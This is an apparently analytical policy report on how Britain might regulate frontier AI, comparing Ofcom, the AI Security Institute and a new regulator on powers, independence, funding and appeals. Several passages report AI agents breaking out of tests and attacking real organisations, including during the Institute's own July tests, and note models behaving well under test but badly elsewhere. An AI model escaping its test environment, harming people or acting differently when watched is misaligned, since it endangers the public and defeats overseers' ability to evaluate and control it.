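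### The £10 million and what followed

In 2024 the Conservative government announced £10 million to help regulators, particularly Ofcom, respond to AI. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the sum "clearly insufficient", especially compared with the UK revenues of the leading developers, in *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*. The committee still supported regulation by sector, but wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if any regulator lacked the powers it needed. It also asked for more money, "commensurate to the scale of the task", Tech Monitor reported.

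Computer Weekly counted at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI. An equal split of the funding would have given each less than £800,000, enough to pay about five specialists for one year at the top salary the AI Security Institute advertised in August 2026.

The Labour government has since set up an AI capability fund for regulators. Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights about it in February but did not say how large it was. The ICO also received money to explore expanding its sandbox, a scheme in which companies develop new products with the regulator's advice. Stephenson, of the equality commission, said ministers had promised to discuss regulators' future needs before the spending review but had not done so with her commission.

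Larger sums have gone elsewhere, including to the Institute. The Prime Minister's Office said in November that the Budget had added £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. It did not mention a share for regulators.

### What Ofcom would bring to the job

Ofcom's biggest advantage is its experience of using legal powers against companies that resist. Its staff have sent binding demands to X and defended Ofcom's decisions in court against Meta. A new regulator would have to learn how to do this while facing some of the best-funded legal teams in the world. A frontier AI law could copy the Online Safety Act's rules on information notices, expert reports and interviews, and apply them to new duties on developers.

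The leading AI developers also have more to lose in Britain than the small foreign websites that have ignored Ofcom's fines. Breeze told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that anyone could see how many people the big technology companies employ by walking around King's Cross, the part of London where Google DeepMind has its offices.

Ofcom already regulates some of the leading AI developers' products, including Google's search engine and chatbots that search the web. If ministers use their new power to extend regulation to standalone chatbots, Ofcom will probably be supervising these developers' public products before a frontier AI law could take effect. A separate regulator would then be questioning the same companies as Ofcom about the same models.

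Parliament could fund Ofcom's new work by charging frontier developers, as it already charges large online services.

Ofcom's independence from ministers may matter even more because the government wants the AI industry's investment. Narayan told the Business and Trade Committee that one of his first acts in the job was to negotiate to bring 100,000 AI chips to Britain. A minister in that position might hesitate to delay a supplier's or a customer's new model. Ofcom's staff would not have to weigh a model's safety against a deal they had made themselves, although Parliament has told regulators to consider economic growth.

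Ofcom already has some of the staff it would need, and it has taken on unfamiliar work before. Parliament would still have to pass a new Act, because ministers' power to extend the Online Safety Act by regulations does not cover unreleased models.

### Who has proposed it

No party, parliamentary committee or expert appears to have proposed Ofcom as the regulator of frontier models by early December 2026.

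*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, from the Oxford Martin School, comes closest to proposing an expanded role for existing regulators, but only in a passing remark. It mentions two ways to add direct regulation to the AI Security Institute's scientific work, an independent frontier regulator or wider responsibilities for existing bodies, and leaves the choice to lawmakers. According to Hersey (2025), in *UK think tank calls for better-resourced regulators not new legislation for AI*, the Tony Blair Institute wanted stronger sector regulators and no all-encompassing AI bill. That would help Ofcom in its present work, but it is not an argument for making Ofcom the regulator of frontier models.

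Others want a different body to regulate AI. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill and a new regulator. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. The campaign group ControlAI wants the AI Security Institute to be the regulator.

Ofcom has not asked for it either. The Foundation for Information Policy Research (FIPR), a British think tank on internet policy, has advised Ofcom to resist taking on AI, beyond matters such as automated content moderation. In *Foundation for Information Policy Research response to Ofcom’s proposed Plan of Work* (2026), FIPR warned that Ofcom could become the de facto regulator of many technologies that have little to do with communications. It suggested a separate AI law might be a better answer.

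### Objections to Ofcom

FIPR argued that a tool such as Grok can exist without any platform and needs different rules from online posts. This is a good reason not to extend the Online Safety Act to frontier models. It is a weaker reason to rule out Ofcom, because Parliament could give Ofcom separate duties in a new Act. Ofcom already enforces rules unrelated to content, including those on postal deliveries and the security of telephone networks.

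Ofcom is also very busy. Breeze estimated in February that it regulated about 150,000 online services, and it may soon have to add chatbots and data centres. According to Professional Security's *MPs on AI*, the 2024 Commons report had already questioned whether regulators had the capacity for AI, citing Ofcom's new online safety powers as an example. But there are only a few frontier developers, and a separate division funded by its own fees could deal with them. Parliament could protect that division's budget, but it would be harder to ensure that Ofcom's board gave it enough attention. If a chatbot harmed a child in the same week that a developer reported a worrying test result, the press, MPs and the board would probably focus mostly on the child's case.

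Some evidence about frontier models is secret. To judge whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a regulator may need intelligence about what terrorists are trying to do, as well as test results that it cannot safely publish. Ofcom would need more security-cleared staff and secure places for them to work. But it has already worked with the Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre to brief organisations about Claude Mythos, according to Digital Watch's *UK Ofcom sets out AI safety and innovation strategy*.

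Parliament has also given Ofcom a role in national security while leaving the main judgement to ministers. Under the Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, ministers decide whether a supplier such as Huawei threatens national security, and can direct Ofcom to gather information on whether telecoms companies are following their orders. A frontier AI law could divide the work in the same way. But ministers would then make the most important decisions, and enforcement would lose much of the independence that makes Ofcom attractive.

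Critics also doubt whether Ofcom measures the right things. Its guidance sets accuracy, robustness, reliability and fairness as the criteria for age checks. FIPR asked whether a check would count as effective if it worked in the supplier's laboratory but not on a real website, and whether Ofcom counted the people who got around it. It wanted an independent audit of the criteria. The same doubt would apply to a frontier model that behaves well in a test and badly elsewhere.

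Results so far give the critics some support. In the Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026), Baroness Keeley, the chair, cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's child safety duties took effect. Nine months is a short time in which to expect a large change, and Ofcom deserves some credit for publishing a disappointing result about its own work. But the finding suggests that companies can adopt the measures a regulator asks for without making people much safer. The Institute's tests have a similar weakness, so giving it the job instead would not remove the problem.

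The hardest objection to answer is about free speech. The Online Safety Act exposes Ofcom to criticism from people who think the state should not influence what social networks allow. Slater, in *Ofcom can’t be trusted to censor social media*, called even Ofcom's older responsibilities "absurdly broad" and objected to its power over online speech. FIPR warned that Ofcom's decisions could affect trade, foreign policy and American arguments about the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

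A developer that did not want inspectors could use this hostility. If Ofcom asked an American company for a model's test results on biological weapons, the company could tell Washington that Britain's speech regulator was now interfering with American AI. The complaint would be unfair, since the request would have nothing to do with anyone's opinions and Parliament deliberately gave Ofcom no general power over lawful speech between adults, but it might still work. A different regulator would not be safe from American pressure either, since the White House had asked companies to withhold models even from the Institute, which has no power over speech. But Ofcom's role as a speech regulator would give opponents an extra argument. Parliament could put frontier models in a separate part of Ofcom, with its own name, board and budget, but that would take much of the work of creating a new regulator.

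## The case for making the Institute the regulator, and for keeping the two apart

If Parliament did not want Ofcom to regulate frontier AI, it could turn the AI Security Institute into the regulator. It could instead give the Institute a legal right to examine models but no power to punish developers, or create a new regulator to make the decisions while the Institute tests models and advises. Campaigners have mostly asked for the Institute to have the powers. The Joint Committee on Human Rights has called for a new regulator, and the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, has argued that the AI Security Institute should not become one.

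### The Institute as regulator

The campaign group ControlAI has published a detailed plan for making the Institute the regulator, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. It places the regulator under DSIT, so it was presumably written before the government abolished that department in July 2026. The regulator would issue three kinds of licence, two of them based on computing power, which is measured in FLOPs, or single steps of arithmetic.

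| Licence | Who would need it | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers that use more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model | A plan for reducing risks, including a way to shut the system down |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that can run more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | Tracking the hardware and checking who the customers are |
| Application | Companies that build products on a licensed model | Keeping the modified model within the safety rules, with automatic approval if its capabilities do not rise significantly |

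The European Union's AI Act uses the same training figure to presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The threshold for data centres is much lower than it looks, because about a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, a type launched in 2022, have a combined theoretical speed of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. At that speed, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take 100 million seconds, or just over three years. The Institute would therefore have to license many data centres that could not train a frontier model on their own in any useful time.

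A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order a developer to shut a model down. The regulator would also ban some capabilities even in models below the thresholds, including the ability to improve or develop other AI systems. Leading developers already use AI to build their next models, so they would breach a strict version of this ban as soon as it took effect.

ControlAI has since drafted an *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which gives the powers to the Home Secretary, who could appoint a public authority to exercise some of them. The draft does not name the Institute, although it would be an obvious choice. The Home Secretary would remain responsible for the authority's decisions and could still use the same powers directly. If appointed, the Institute would enforce the law as a minister's agent, with much less independence than the regulator in ControlAI's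 earlier plan.

The draft bill would solve a practical problem for the Institute's testers, who now depend on developers' promises not to log their work. Under section 25, an inspector could test a developer's system, stop the developer's staff from watching except to give technical help, and forbid the developer to keep the detailed results.

Other supporters want a smaller change. The petition *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, listed on Parallel Parliament, asks for legal authority to evaluate new models before release and block those that pose a threat. In the June debate on Claude Fable 5, recorded in Hansard, a peer asked for a similar power to delay or prevent launches. A power over launches would be simpler to run than a licensing system, but it would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research.

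### A right of access without a power to punish

Parliament could instead give the Institute a legal right to the access it now negotiates for, with a minimum number of weeks for testing. If a developer refused access, the Institute could ask a court to order it, and a developer that ignored the order would be in contempt of court. The Institute could not fine the developer, license it or delay a release.

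Britain already separates the investigation of plane crashes from the regulation of airlines. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch can enter a crash site, take away wreckage and question witnesses, and obstructing its inspectors is a crime. But it cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft. It publishes findings and recommendations, and the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, decides what to require of airlines.

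This design is compatible with the position of the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. In November the committee listed the lack of a statutory power of access among the ten gaps it identified. It also wrote that the Institute "is not a regulator", and that the government must protect and strengthen the voluntary co-operation that has made the Institute's work possible. A right of access would fill the gap without giving the Institute any other power over the companies.

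A right of access would go further than the "statutory footing" that the government once promised the Institute. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, ministers wanted to strengthen the Institute's voluntary collaboration with developers. An Act written for that purpose would have made the Institute harder for a minister to close, but a developer could still have refused to hand over a model.

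In 2026, a right of access would have given the Institute a legal claim to Claude Mythos 5.1, the model Anthropic withheld, but only if the Act covered models supplied only to selected customers abroad. It would not have affected the release of Claude Fable 5, because the Institute had already tested that model and Anthropic still decided whether to launch it.

### A separate regulator

Under the third design, a new regulator would make binding decisions about frontier models, and the Institute would supply much of the evidence. Suppose the Institute found that a model from Calder, the imaginary developer in Manchester, gave useful advice on growing a dangerous pathogen. The Institute would send its results to the regulator, which would hear Calder's reply and decide whether the risk was acceptable under the law. If it was not, the regulator could order Calder to postpone the release. If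 Calder ignored the order, the regulator would fine it or go to court.

The clearest call for a new regulator came on 14 September in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), which describes a single, independent body with a basis in law. The body would monitor harms from AI, receive people's concerns, write codes of practice, set transparency requirements and punish wrongdoing. Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, said it should have "the teeth to ensure enforcement".

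Rijo (2026) adds in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that the regulator would be able to pull systems off the market. Systems that posed a high risk to human rights would need approval before anyone could provide or use them. The committee thought the EU's AI Act might be a useful starting point for deciding what each company in the supply chain should have to check.

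The committee's report discusses the new regulator and the Institute in separate parts of its last chapter. The committee criticised the Institute's lack of statutory power and existing regulators' inability to test AI systems before release or prevent their release. The new regulator could work with the Institute, supplying the missing powers while the Institute runs the tests.

*From Turing to Tomorrow*, a July 2025 paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, recommends a regulator with a narrower job. It would be flexible and principles-based, and would oversee only the most advanced AI development. Principles-based law states what a company must achieve and lets the company choose how. An Act might say that a developer must be able to detect when its agents break out of a test, without listing the monitoring tools it must use. Parliament would not have to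 amend the Act each time the technology changed. But a developer could not always tell in advance whether it had done enough, and would have more room to contest a fine.

The Commons business committee believes government should decide which risks society accepts, which would make the Institute an adviser. The committee also proposed a legal duty on AI developers to prevent harm, though its summary did not say who should enforce it. The report therefore supports keeping decisions about acceptable risk away from the Institute, but it is weaker evidence of support for a new regulator.

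The Tony Blair Institute was more hesitant. Its *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), which drew on discussions with people from industry, universities and campaign groups, concluded that a new regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed". It recorded a debate about whether Parliament should create one soon or leave it to a later bill. In the meantime, ministers might hold some of the powers.

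### Rights and catastrophic risks

The human rights committee and the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed regulators that would do very different work. Much of the committee's evidence concerned organisations that use AI. The committee heard about software that flagged workers for disciplinary action without good reason, profiling that disproportionately affected Black and minority ethnic prisoners, and facial recognition in public places. A worker who has lost a job because of such software needs a regulator that takes complaints and understands equality law. That regulator would have to deal with thousands of employers and public bodies, most of which had bought their software from someone else.

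A regulator of frontier development would deal with a few companies, and might never receive a complaint from the public. Its staff would need security clearance, access to unreleased models and enough technical knowledge to question a developer's account of a test. If it succeeded in preventing harm, it would have few victims to cite when asking for funding.

A single body could struggle to do both jobs. Complaints would arrive every day and a dangerous model might appear once a year, so managers would be tempted to move staff to the complaints. If ministers cared mainly about national security, managers might instead move staff away from them. If the Institute became the only AI regulator and kept its present priorities, which do not centre on bias and discrimination, it would do very little for the people the human rights committee was most worried about.

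But Rijo reported that the committee also wanted to prohibit very powerful AI systems, including artificial superintelligence, that risked causing widespread and very serious harm and could evade human control. A regulator staffed mainly by experts on discrimination could not judge whether a new model could evade human control. It would have to ask the Institute, and would need enough scientists of its own to understand the answer.

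Parliament could create two regulators, or one regulator with two divisions and separate budgets. The business committee also treated the subjects separately, proposing a framework of digital rights alongside the duty on developers to prevent harm. Two regulators would sometimes have an interest in the same product, such as a chatbot that manipulated vulnerable people and could also write malicious code. They could settle most of these cases by agreeing which would lead.

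In a debate on 4 June, Lord Harper, a Conservative peer, opposed having a single AI regulator. He said that existing regulators should instead adopt a set of principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation (Parallel Parliament, 2026). His objection is stronger against the human rights committee's plan than against a regulator for frontier models. Existing regulators already have some power over hiring software and benefits decisions, but none of them can act on the grounds that a model in training is dangerous.

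### Would the Institute lose the developers' co-operation?

The main argument for separation is that developers trust the Institute because it cannot punish them. The Tony Blair Institute compared the AI Security Institute to Britain's National Physical Laboratory and the United States' National Institute of Standards and Technology, scientific bodies that do not regulate. It argued that the AI Security Institute would lose its position as a trusted, independent technical body if it became a regulator.

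The argument is plausible. Today, an engineer who explains a developer's unfinished safeguard to the Institute is asking for help finding its faults. If the Institute could fine her employer, the company's lawyers would want to approve what she said. The Institute would receive every document the law required, but it might no longer get advice on how to bring out a model's full abilities from the people who have worked with it for months.

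Other industries have kept working with regulators that do their own science. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency decides which medicines companies may sell in Britain, and its laboratory tests batches of vaccine before patients receive them. Vaccine makers co-operate because they cannot sell the product otherwise. The laboratory's tests are also well established and depend much less on informal help from the manufacturer than tests of AI models do. One organisation can therefore both test and regulate when the law gives companies no choice, but AI developers might still become less open than some of them are now.

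Co-operation can also fail when the testing body has no powers. Anthropic and then the White House interrupted the Institute's access in 2026, even though Britain had not imposed any rules on the developers. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted, only legislation would end the Institute's dependence on the developers' goodwill, although a law would be less effective against a request from the American government.

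The developers' own views may also have changed. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that his proposals came partly from talks with the leading laboratories, including Anthropic. Some people in that world believed that "intervention is needed", according to the transcript published by Byrne. A company that has said this to a Prime Minister would find it awkward to stop co-operating because Parliament had intervened. But it might support intervention in general and still fight a law that let officials postpone its next release.

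Separation would also protect developers' trust less than its supporters suggest. The Tony Blair Institute wanted the AI Security Institute to share information with regulators, partly so that those regulators could hold developers to account for breaking their safety commitments. If a developer knows that the AI Security Institute may pass a bad result to a regulator, its lawyers have almost as much reason to be careful as they would if the AI Security Institute were the regulator.

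Parliament could reduce this problem by protecting some of what developers tell the Institute. Air accident investigators work under similar rules. They publish their conclusions but normally keep witness statements and cockpit voice recordings confidential unless a court orders their release. A frontier AI law could require the Institute to report a dangerous capability to the regulator but keep confidential what the developer's engineers said while helping with the test. The rule would be hard to write, because an engineer's remark may be the only reason the testers found the capability.

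The Tony Blair Institute's argument also depends on how serious the risks are. In September 2024 it wrote that the frontier models of the time posed limited risks and did not justify a restrictive approach. Nobody yet needed regulatory powers then, so they would not have been worth losing some of the developers' openness. Since then, AI agents have broken out of tests and attacked real organisations. The powers would still make developers somewhat less open, but Britain would now benefit more from having them.

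### The conflict of roles

An organisation that both tests and regulates AI models has its own decisions to defend. Suppose the Institute licensed a model in March and discovered in May that the model could help someone make a nerve agent. Publishing the discovery would show that the licence was a mistake. Honest scientists would publish anyway, but managers might ask for another round of checks first. If a different body had granted the licence, the Institute would have less reason to hesitate.

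Conversely, a regulator that had publicly accused a developer of carelessness would want its laboratory to find evidence of it. Even if this never influenced a test, the developer would say it had, and foreign governments might take the Institute's results less seriously. Cavanaugh and Camilleri thought the Institute could act as an honest broker in international research on AI safety, partly because neither the United States nor China created it. Enforcing British law against American companies would make that role harder.

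The Institute's accident in July, when agents in its tests attacked real people and organisations, is another reason to keep the two apart. If the Institute had been the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself or not investigate at all. A separate regulator could have inspected the Institute's test environment as it would a developer's. For that, the Act would have to expressly bind the Crown, but the main prohibitions in ControlAI's draft bill already do so, which shows that the drafting is not difficult.

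Keeping the two apart also has a weakness. A regulator that relied on the Institute for all its technical knowledge might approve whatever the Institute concluded, because nobody at the regulator would be able to say why a finding that a model was safe enough might be wrong. The regulator would then sign, and defend in court, decisions that the Institute had in effect made.

### How the designs compare

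The table assumes that Parliament gives the Institute only the powers each design requires.

| | Institute as regulator | Institute with a right of access | Separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory if the regulator can order a developer to let the Institute test |
| Independence from ministers | The Institute would have to leave the Cabinet Office | The Institute could stay there, but the minister could influence how it used the right | The regulator would be independent, and the Institute could stay close to ministers |
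| Conflict of roles | The Institute would judge developers on its own tests | Little conflict, since it would make no decisions about release | Little conflict, if the regulator could question the tests |
| Time to set up | Short, once Parliament had passed an Act | Shortest | Longest |
| Speed in an emergency | One body could test a model and suspend it | The Institute could only warn people | Two bodies would have to act |
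| Hiring | Lawyers and investigators | Few new staff | Lawyers, investigators and a second group of AI experts |
| Appeal | Against a decision by the body that ran the test | Against a demand for access | Against a regulator that had already reviewed the test |

If the Institute became a regulator, it could not keep its close ties to the Cabinet Office and the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce, because a developer it acted against would argue that Downing Street had decided the case. The government would then lose an adviser that can get the Prime Minister's attention at once.

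The AI Security Institute would still need protection if the regulator were separate. A minister who wanted a particular model to launch could cut the budget for the tests the regulator relied on, without interfering with the regulator itself. The Tony Blair Institute proposed making the AI Security Institute an arm's-length body, which is a public body that ministers fund but do not run from day to day. It based the proposal on the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' information. The Guardian has a legal basis and issues guidance, but the Information Commissioner's Office has the power to enforce data protection law.

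The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an earlier government body for AI policy, was supposed to become independent but never did. In the same paper, the Tony Blair Institute said it believed this had made the Centre less effective. Ministers can easily promise independence and then postpone it, so an Act would have to grant it from the start.

An independent Institute would also have to answer to Parliament. On 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to Henry de Zoete, the Institute's director, that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. The Institute was dealing with its own accident and a move between departments that summer, so the delay may not be typical. But MPs would reasonably want more than a promise to respond faster from a body that could shut down a company's main product.

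**Speed.** Creating a regulator from nothing can take years. An official review recommended an independent regulator for English football in November 2021, and Parliament did not pass the Act that created it until July 2025, partly because of a general election. In July a peer put the pace of frontier AI at three generations of models in twelve months. At that rate, about eleven generations would appear in the time between the football review and the Act.

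Most of that time went on politics and legislation, and every option for regulating AI would need an Act. A new regulator would add delay after that, while it found premises, wrote its procedures and hired its first staff. The government could start that work early, as it did for football by setting up a shadow regulator before the bill became law. The Institute could lend the new body some of its staff, provided those staff did not judge models they had tested.

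In an emergency, letting the Institute suspend a model itself would be quickest. A separate regulator could act almost as quickly if the Act let it make a short emergency order based on a preliminary report from the Institute, then required it to hold a full hearing within days.

A separate regulator would probably not cost a great deal. At the Institute's top advertised salary, fifty specialists would cost £7.25 million a year before pensions and equipment, about 6% of the extra £120 million the Institute received in October. The regulator would need people who could interpret the Institute's test results and notice what was missing, but it would not need to repeat the tests.

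Finding fifty such people would be harder than paying them, because the new body would compete for them with the AI companies and the Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri called the Institute's technical staff "its most critical asset" and warned against overstretching them. They were writing about other possible tasks, but enforcement would stretch the same people. Some staff who gave up large salaries to study dangerous models may not want to spend six months preparing a witness statement. Others might be more willing to stay if developers could no longer ignore their findings. There is no good evidence on which group is larger.

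A developer ordered to postpone a launch may lose a great deal of money, so it needs a quick way to appeal. If the Institute were the regulator, the first outsider to examine its test would be a judge. With a separate regulator, someone who understood AI would hear the developer's objections to the test before a judge did. Fewer weak cases would reach the tribunal, and the judge would have a reasoned decision to review.

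Secret tests would make appeals difficult under either arrangement. If an inspector could keep a test secret from the developer, as ControlAI's draft bill allows, the developer would struggle to show that the result was wrong. In national security cases involving secret evidence, British courts can have a security-cleared lawyer represent the excluded side, but the lawyer cannot discuss the secret material with that side. Parliament could extend this procedure to frontier AI, but developers would have good reason to object because it is a poor substitute for seeing the evidence.

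The draft bill contains no right of appeal against a suspension notice or an emergency direction. The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction even if the company had broken no rule, for up to six months at a time, and could renew it after giving Parliament the reasons. The draft sets no limit on how long a suspension notice can last. A company could still ask the High Court for judicial review, but that is too little protection against a power this large. The court would mainly consider whether the Home Secretary had acted lawfully and rationally, and would not usually decide for itself whether the model was dangerous.

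### What the government has said

The government's plans in 2024 were closer to separation. The Tony Blair Institute cited media reports that the proposed AI bill would make developers' voluntary commitments binding and turn the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body. No such bill appeared, and ministers later gave much vaguer answers about the AI Security Institute.

In July 2025 an MP asked whether the Institute would get statutory powers. Feryal Clark, then a minister at DSIT, answered that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems at the point of use. That October a peer asked about plans to give the Institute "binding regulatory functions". Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government on 28 October that the Institute was committed to rigorous research into the most serious emerging risks, and that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems.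 She added that the government wanted the country to be ready for the changes AI would bring. She did not say whether the Institute would ever have binding functions.

Ministers kept to this line in the first half of 2026. In April, Narayan wrote that the Institute's role was to "build an evidence base" about the risks and inform the government's decisions, according to Hansard. On 20 May an MP asked whether voluntary commitments made through the Institute were enough, given scientists' warnings that advanced AI could threaten human existence. According to Westminster Brief, the minister pointed to rules on the use of AI and to the new power over chatbots, neither of which would let the Institute examine a model against its developer's wishes.

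In his September letter to the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was examining how the rules and existing institutions needed to respond to the technology. Those institutions could include the Institute, but he did not mention it.

When Burnham proposed independent verification on 30 November, he did not say whether the outside experts would come from the Institute, or what would happen if a company refused to give them access. Reynolds, his business secretary, has since opposed making such pre-release testing a legal duty. Unless the government overrules him, the experts will need a company's consent to test its models before release.
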